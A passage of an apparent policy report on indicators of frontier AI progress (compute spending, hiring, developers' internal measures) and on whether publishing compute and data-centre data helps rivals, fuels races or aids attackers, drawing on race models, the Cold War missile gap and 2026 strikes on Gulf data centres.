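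The amount of compute this money buys is much harder to estimate. At the prices used earlier, spending half of the $700 billion on chips would buy 22 million H100e if they were all Nvidia B300s and 68 million if they were all Google TPUv7s. Prices also change, so spending can rise without a matching rise in compute. Some types of memory became more than six times as expensive in 2025, and CNAS reports that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than it had several years before.

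Plans can also run into a shortage of chips. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from 4 million to 3 million, reportedly because TSMC lacked packaging capacity. If the million chips cut from the forecast were TPUv7s, they would have provided as much computing power as 2.3 million H100s, more than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025. Even 3 million now looks ambitious, because Epoch AI's estimates imply that Broadcom shipped only about 1.7 million TPUs in the first three quarters, though the analysts may have counted chips that Broadcom doesn't handle.

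The earliest financial signal comes from chipmakers' investment budgets. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and a new chip factory takes two to four years to build. A government that knew this in 2024 could have predicted a chip shortage in 2026, though only at the level of the whole industry.

Orders are less reliable than budgets. During the chip shortage that followed the pandemic, customers placed duplicate orders to make sure they got enough, and manufacturers built too much capacity in response. TSMC's chief executive has said he is "very nervous" about whether demand for AI chips is real. TSMC knows far more about its customers' plans than any official does, so officials have at least as much reason to be wary of a press release about a chip deal.

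Anthropic's accounts show how much a company's commitments can differ from its payments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If spending keeps growing fourfold a year, Anthropic will spend about $100 billion over the next four quarters. Its commitments due within twelve months total $70 billion, so it would need further deals to stay on trend. But some of its longer-term contracts may fall through, so its current commitments could easily understate its spending next year and overstate it over the next decade.

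Financial data may become a better signal as companies run short of money. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding at the same rate, so trouble in credit markets could be an early sign of fewer chip orders. But in an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. This is consistent with CNAS's view that the obstacle is chip supply. While chips are the bottleneck, another $10 billion of fundraising is better evidence of who will get them than of how many there will be.

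Listed companies have to report their spending, and audited figures are hard to fake. Coverage is much worse for private companies and for anything a state pays for directly.

### Job postings and researchers' moves

A company that wants to build something new usually has to hire people who know how. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the postings open in March 2026. OpenAI had 21 for work on its own chips. Anthropic had none, but it was recruiting people to oversee data centre design and others to build realistic environments for training AI agents on long tasks.

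Job postings like these show the direction a company is taking, which chip counts can't. They don't always give much warning. OpenAI announced its chip project in October 2025, five months before the postings that Denain and Hutcheson counted, and Broadcom was shipping the chip by September 2026. Postings are also a poor measure of effort, because one posting may lead to ten hires or to none. Research made up only 12% of Anthropic's open roles and 7% of OpenAI's, and sales was the largest category at both.

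Job postings add more to what is known about Chinese developers, whose accounts and sites are harder to study. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers six companies. DeepSeek was hiring for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, so satellite analysts know where to look. MiniMax wanted people to help build its own data centres. One ByteDance job required experience with Nvidia's software, and another favoured applicants who knew Huawei's Ascend chips. But the postings did not cover compute rented abroad, and Wu and colleagues couldn't tell from them how much work each company did on Chinese chips.

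Job postings could also reveal companies that are starting to develop AI. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a program that picks out AI development jobs from US postings between January 2010 and February 2026. CSET used it to estimate national demand for these workers. A government could use a similar program to find companies advertising such jobs for the first time.

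The number of people a company employs is a bad guide to its models. Caixin Global's *China's AI hiring boom belies a struggling job market* (2026) gives headcounts of about 300 for Moonshot AI, over 400 for MiniMax and over 1,000 for Z.ai, against tens of thousands at the internet giants. National totals are no better. On one Chinese recruitment platform, growth in new AI postings rose from 36.5% in 2024 to 74.1% in 2025. Meanwhile DeepSeek fell further behind the frontier. (Most of those postings were probably for jobs that have nothing to do with frontier models.)

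Governments can also learn from researchers' careers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. American officials who relied on visa records or departures from American universities would have missed most of the team, even though the papers listed their names.

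Star hires can also be a misleading sign of which company will lead in AI. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals, some with pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. A year later, its best model was seven months behind the frontier, the same gap as Llama 4 Maverick had before the hires. The hires may still have kept Meta from falling further behind.

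Hiring may also become harder to interpret as AI does more of the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Over the same period, junior technical jobs became a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring. Someone who saw only the hiring figures might have mistaken this for a slowdown.

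None of these studies tests whether hiring predicts the capability of later models, so its lead time and error rate as an indicator are unknown. One way to test this would be to check job postings from early 2024 to see whether OpenAI began advertising for more reinforcement learning specialists before it released o1. Even if hiring did predict capability, it might not continue to, since a company can post jobs it doesn't mean to fill, or recruit privately.

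### What developers measure themselves

Developers know how good their unreleased models are and how much of their research those models do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI is speeding up AI development. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led, under human supervision, 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

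This could be an early sign of faster progress, but nobody knows how the share will grow. A straight line through the two figures reaches 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve reaches it in October 2026. In an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027. The estimates also depend on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Outside evaluators can make such figures more credible. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research.

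The assessment surprised specialists. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Davidson wrote afterwards that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. The internal data probably contained information that chip counts and public benchmarks did not, since specialists learned this much from the report.

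Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so nobody else can fully check the reasoning. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government with the same access as METR would have had more evidence than the public does, and could have had it months before the models came out.

Some internal measures are much worse proxies for AI progress than others. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code a day as in 2024. METR estimates that the pace of progress has only about doubled, so an official who relied on code volume would have badly overestimated the acceleration.

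Internal data can also make AI look weaker than benchmarks do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam had to convert ECI scores into time horizons and the companies' work is messier than METR's tasks, but a conversion error would have to be enormous to explain them by itself.

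A developer has reasons to overstate or understate these numbers. A high share of AI-led research impresses investors, and a low one may keep regulators away. A developer in a rival country can decline to provide any numbers.

### Finding an unexpected developer

Meituan, a Chinese company best known for delivering food, is a useful test of how these signals work together. Wu and colleagues mention that it has developed its own 560-billion-parameter model, which they did not learn from job postings. By Meituan's own account, the model uses 27 billion parameters for the average token and trained on more than 20 trillion tokens:

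6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about the size of DeepSeek-V3's run. About 1,000 H100s could complete it in 90 days at 40% utilisation, drawing 1.5 megawatts. Satellite analysts would not notice a site that small. Epoch AI's estimates of developers' compute leave out Chinese companies, and Meituan's accounts mostly cover its delivery business.

An intelligence service might want to find companies like Meituan before they release a model. In a hypothetical example, the service starts with 200 large Chinese technology companies, 10 of which are training large models from scratch. Eight of those 10 advertise for engineers with experience of large-scale pretraining, and so do about 10 (5%) of the other 190. A search of job postings therefore produces about 18 companies, fewer than half of which are training large models from scratch.

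Next, the service checks customs and cloud records for clusters of at least 1,000 recent chips. If 90% of the developers on the list have such a cluster, and 30% of the other companies do, the list shrinks to about seven developers and three false leads. Officials would investigate ten companies instead of 200, but they would miss three developers.

The calculation wrongly assumes that the two clues are independent. A delivery company that buys chips for its recommendation system will also hire engineers to run them, so checking for chips would remove fewer false leads than calculated. The service could still use the size of each cluster to estimate how large a training run to expect. Financing data would add little for Meituan, which can pay for a run like this out of its ordinary business, but could help a lot with a start-up. The service would have to test the model to learn how capable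 it was.

### The signals side by side

Compute data give early warning and also cover developers that don't cooperate. Faking them with a decoy data centre full of real chips would be very expensive. A government that already knows which developer to watch would learn more about capability from benchmarks than from compute data, and more about timing from the developer's internal data, if it could get them.

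| Signal | Lead time | Coverage | Error | Ease of faking | Who, when or how capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 3 months to almost 4 years | Good for large American sites, poor for China and small clusters | Site power usually within a factor of 1.4, smuggled chips within about 2.4 | Hard to fake, easier to hide | Who could train a large model, and how soon |
| Benchmarks | None for a record model, 1 to 9 months or so for its followers | Any released model, but no unreleased ones | Time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, though growth rates are steadier | Moderate, harder with secret questions | How capable |
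| Spending and financing | Months for a company, 2 to 4 years for factory investment | Good for listed companies, poor for private and state projects | About a factor of 3 in converting dollars to compute | Easy for announcements, hard for audited spending | Who is expanding, and roughly when |
| Hiring | Unknown | Any company that advertises | Unknown | Easy | Who is entering the field, and in what direction |
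| Developers' internal measures | Probably weeks to months | Only developers that cooperate | METR's estimate of a doubled pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times | Easy without an outside check | When, and how capable |

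## Whether publishing compute data helps rivals or speeds up races

Developers can't easily stop outsiders from counting chips and photographing buildings. This makes compute data useful to governments, but publishing it may be dangerous. A competitor could learn how strong a developer is, and a government that sees a gap between countries could race harder to close or widen it. An attacker could learn which building holds the most valuable chips. The risks depend on which data is published, since an attacker needs a building's address, while people can argue about which country is winning using only national totals.

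### What competitors learn

Companies' strongest case for secrecy concerns their efficiency. A model's test scores are public, so anyone who also knows its training compute can estimate how much performance its developer gets from each operation. When Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, other developers learned that this was possible. OpenAI published its pretraining losses even though it acknowledged that doing so informs competitors.

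A developer's stock of chips is much less of a secret. Epoch AI based its figure for Anthropic on OpenAI's, so the public learned from a competitor. Google and SpaceX compete with Anthropic and also rent chips to it, so they already know how much of their capacity it has taken. Such companies learn little from a public estimate that could easily be 30% off. A start-up would learn more, but couldn't do much with the information without chips of its own.

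### Two models of a race

Governments may react to a rival's position by taking more risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down:

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds the AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between them, so at an enmity of 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

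The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if neither knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that number, so the stronger team, with a capability of 1.5, chooses 0.75 whoever it faces. If it learns that its rival's capability is 1.4, it has to assume that the rival will drop safety altogether to win. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so the stronger team needs a score of at least 1.4 to stay ahead and can choose a safety level of at most 0.1. If the rival's capability is 0.3, the stronger team can choose full safety, a level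 of 1, and still win with a score of 0.5.

Teams that know nothing take no risks here because each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by 0.02 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.01. But it would also add 0.02 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team wins anyway, and that loss of 0.01 cancels out the gain.

A government can't bring back that kind of ignorance, because developers know how many chips they have. Publishing compute data moves them from knowing only their own position towards knowing everyone's. On average this raises the risk in the example from 33% to 42%, but the effect depends on how hostile the teams are and how much their capabilities vary. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the same formulas give a risk that falls from 56% when each team knows only its own capability to 42% when each knows both teams' capabilities.

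Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. In their model luck also matters:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a team wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. When m is low, cutting safety gains a team very little, so even closely matched rivals have less reason to do it. Publication then helps on balance, because without it a weak team that doesn't know how strong its rival is may take risks in the hope of winning. When m is high, the danger that closely matched rivals will cut safety outweighs this benefit.

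In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, publication lowers the risk if m is below 6 and raises it if m is above 6. The harm can be small. For the same enmity and maximum capability, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which cover the extreme case where the higher score always wins, give a risk of about 49% with or without publication.

It isn't obvious which case describes AI. DeepSeek came within a few months of the frontier with a small cluster, and Meta fell behind despite having a huge one, so a lead in compute doesn't seem very decisive so far, which favours publication. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, argues that this will change because developers with more compute find better algorithms, and AI systems doing AI research will turn that advantage into a lasting lead.

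The effect of publication also depends on the size of the gap between rivals, which looks larger in compute than in capability. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but Chinese AI models have sometimes been only two or three months behind. Models of technology races suggest that publication would calm the race if governments judge it by compute, but could make it worse if they judge it by test scores. A large gap may not calm bitter enemies, however. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile holds back from using a dangerous technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work showing that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

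Neither race model lets teams respond by spending more, which is what people usually mean by an arms race. Capability is fixed in both, so a team can respond to bad news only by cutting safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify fixing capability by arguing that such races are too short for budgets to grow much, but OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025 alone. Both models also have a single winner, while Anthropic expects the contest to continue indefinitely. Finally, both assume that published information is correct, but compute estimates are often wrong.

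### The missile gap

The best historical test comes from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was getting far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads between continents. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a history published by the CIA, attributes this mistake to Soviet secrecy and deception, a shortage of intelligence, biased analysis and real successes in Soviet missile tests. After the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the US started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

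American analysts had so little evidence that in 1960 they described three possible Soviet missile programmes. Under the fastest, Soviet planners could be confident by mid-1961 of severely damaging most US bomber bases in one salvo, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*. U-2 spy planes and then Corona satellites gradually provided better evidence. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies sharply lowered their estimate of Soviet missile strength, as the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows.

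| Source of the figure | Date it refers to | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|---|
| US estimate from 1959 | Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 |
| US Air Force intelligence, dissenting in September 1961 | Mid-1961 | About 50 |
| US estimate from September 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | 1961 | 4 |
| US Air Force intelligence, September 1961 | Mid-1963 | About 250 |
| US estimate from September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75 to 125 |
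| Later US estimate | October 1963 | 105 to 120 |

The 1959 forecast was at least 35 times too high. The agencies' forecast using the new evidence was close to a later estimate of 105 to 120 launchers, also published by the Office of the Historian. The analysts had good coverage of only a little over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. This was enough to rule out a large Soviet force because big launch sites, like large data centres, take a long time to build and are hard to hide.

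Better information didn't stop the build-up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US had 40 ICBMs in 1961 and over 1,000 by 1965, so it built nearly all of them after learning that it was ahead. The false estimates help explain why the programmes started, but other causes must explain the size of the final force. Bird and Bird do credit the corrected estimates with giving officials a sounder basis for weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963.

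The episode also shows that exaggerated estimates can spread when only the government has the evidence. U-2 photographs had shown no large Soviet missile force, but President Eisenhower wouldn't use them to answer his critics because the flights were secret. Newspapers printed exaggerated figures based on leaks. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and kept doing so after officials had briefed him privately.

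Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union could perhaps have prevented a dangerous race by giving credible evidence of how few missiles it had. They use Sputnik to show that information can also speed up a race. Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority, but after the Soviet launch made it public that the US was narrowly behind, the US sped up its programme and launched a satellite four months later. They also note that South Africa hid its nuclear programme and avoided a race with its rivals. But South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, so other governments have little reason to see this case as an argument for secrecy.

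The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Governments feared the missiles themselves, but chips are only one input to an AI model. A perfect count of Soviet missiles would have shown whether the Soviets were ahead, while a perfect count of DeepSeek's chips would have made officials too relaxed about its next model. The truth in 1961 also reassured worried Americans. Public data on AI already put the US far ahead, so an accurate figure would be most likely to alarm China's government. Finally, two governments controlled the missiles, whereas most AI chips belong to competing companies that use them mainly for ordinary business.

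### How people use published gaps

Published compute figures are already part of the debate over competition with China. Anthropic cites an analysis showing that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. Anthropic uses these numbers to argue that export controls work and that the US should close the remaining loopholes, which could secure it a lead of 12 to 24 months.

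Anthropic also presents this argument for widening the gap as an argument for safety. It expects that in a close race, companies would release models without proper testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It adds that talks with China on safety are more likely to succeed if the US has a large lead.

Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this. When both teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A wider gap means more safety if nothing else changes. But Chinese leaders may see export controls as a hostile act, which could raise the enmity. Suppose the gap and the enmity are both 0.5, so the leader chooses full safety. If new controls widen the gap to 0.6 but raise the enmity to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.6. Nobody knows the real numbers, but anyone who uses a compute gap to justify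 tougher controls should consider both effects.

Others use compute data to argue for restraint. Barnett argues that rival governments would agree to limit AI development only if they could check each other's chips. He cites public datasets from Epoch AI and from Pilz and colleagues as evidence that most AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, which would make such checks easier. He also warns that governments might refuse to open military sites to inspectors or stockpile chips before an agreement took effect.

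Some proposals call for both cooperating with China and staying ahead of it. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to draw up guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. The same recommendations include extending the American lead, which Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes partly as a way to buy time to manage risks.

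None of this shows that published data made anyone race harder. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) had called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. The figures in the 2026 paper gave the company more support for a position it already held. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policy because it competes with Chinese developers. Showing that publication speeds up a race would require a case in which a government changed its plans after seeing a published estimate, and no such case seems to be known.

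### Attacks on data centres in 2026

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, made the danger to buildings much less hypothetical. Iran and the United States attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, as The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports. Iran hit an Amazon site in Bahrain again in July. (Egypt Independent dates the first attack in Bahrain to the end of April.)

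Iran seems to have chosen its targets for their owners and customers, and an attacker with these motives doesn't need to know how much computing power a site has. Its Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites they planned to strike in the region, including some belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Iran said it had attacked the Bahrain site again because Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) similarly blames American policy for making such sites a test of loyalty to the US and part of its military infrastructure.

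Secrecy didn't stop Iran from finding the most prominent site either. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster, and a caption saying that nothing stays hidden from them. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters, which reported that it had not been public. Iran had therefore found the site without a public tracker, or at least without one Reuters knew of.

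Publishing locations can still do harm. A group with no satellites or spies, such as a small band of saboteurs, would gain much more than Iran from a free list of sites ranked by size. It could use the ranking to see where an attack would do the most damage, and detailed images to find the substation and cooling equipment. But local residents and newspapers already know about construction projects of that size, so leaving a site off a map would give limited protection.

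The attacks may also make compute data worse. The UAE had planned a 26-square-kilometre, 5-gigawatt campus, of which Stargate UAE is the first phase. According to The Straits Times, officials now expect to spread most of the rest across the country and are considering putting some facilities underground or inside mountains. Analysts would find these sites harder to spot and their cooling harder to measure. If other governments do the same, the concentration that Barnett relies on will also fall.

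### Who learns something new

Publishing compute data is least useful to governments that can collect it themselves. China has its own satellites, and its analysts can read American permits, company accounts and newspapers. A public dataset saves them some work and lets them check their own estimates. The US government also has satellites and can demand records from American companies.

Even a middle-sized power can get satellite images from friendly countries. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that Iran acquired a Chinese-built satellite in 2024, and that several news organisations found Iran had received targeting data from Russia and images from China. There is no evidence that Iranian forces used images from American satellite companies.

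Smaller states, legislators and the public have few sources on computing power other than published data. Even the World Bank and economists at the Federal Reserve relied on public datasets. A legislator may get a secret briefing but can't quote it in a debate on export controls. Without public estimates, voters and most governments would have to rely on figures from companies and officials who want something from them.

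During the war, the Washington Post identified 217 damaged or destroyed structures at US military sites, far more damage than had been publicly acknowledged. It used Iranian satellite images, which it checked against older American images and less detailed European ones. Public compute data could similarly let outsiders expose a false claim about a rival's data centres.

### Delay, totals and confidential sharing

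Satellite companies tried delaying publication during the war in the Middle East. Planet Labs, an American company that photographs most of the world's land every day, first held back its images of the region for four days. It extended the delay to two weeks in March (Arana, 2026, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*). In April, at the US government's request, it stopped releasing new images indefinitely, except for urgent needs. Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, thought two weeks was enough to stop enemies from using the images for targeting and doubted that the indefinite hold was justified.

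A data centre will be in the same place in two weeks or two years, so delaying publication doesn't hide its location as it can for troops and ships. Delay is better at protecting a developer's competitive position. At the rate OpenAI's compute grew in 2025, a figure published six months late would be less than half the current one. But the same delay would eliminate the advance warning of a new model that chip sales provide, though data centre construction would still give useful warning.

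A government could publish national totals and keep the list of sites to itself. This would make an attacker's work harder, except in a country with only one large site. It would also hide the position of individual developers. But it would not slow a race between countries, because people already use national totals to argue about who is winning. Outsiders would also find it harder to spot a mistake like Epoch AI's fourfold overestimate at Fairwater inside a national total.

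Sharing data only with governments allows the most detail. Each developer could give officials its current figures, including how much compute it uses for research, without revealing them to competitors or attackers. The missile gap shows the risk of relying on this alone, because secret evidence didn't correct the public debate, and agencies that saw the same evidence still disagreed. In September 1961 the US Air Force's intelligence chief thought the Soviet Union had at least twice as many launchers as the other agencies did. An air force that wants more missiles has a reason to prefer a high estimate, as might an AI agency that wants a bigger budget.

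Confidential sharing within one country also can't reassure a rival country. To reassure each other, governments would have to exchange data and allow some way of checking it, such as visits to a sample of sites. They could do this without publishing addresses or telling companies about their competitors. But a government that is further behind than its rival thinks may prefer to bluff, as the Soviet Union did.

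These remedies work better in combination. A government could publish national totals promptly and developers' totals after about six months, and leave out detailed images of power and cooling equipment. It could give vetted outside researchers access to the site data so they can check the totals. Private trackers will keep publishing the locations of large sites whatever the government decides, so the sites' owners will need to protect them assuming that attackers know where they are.
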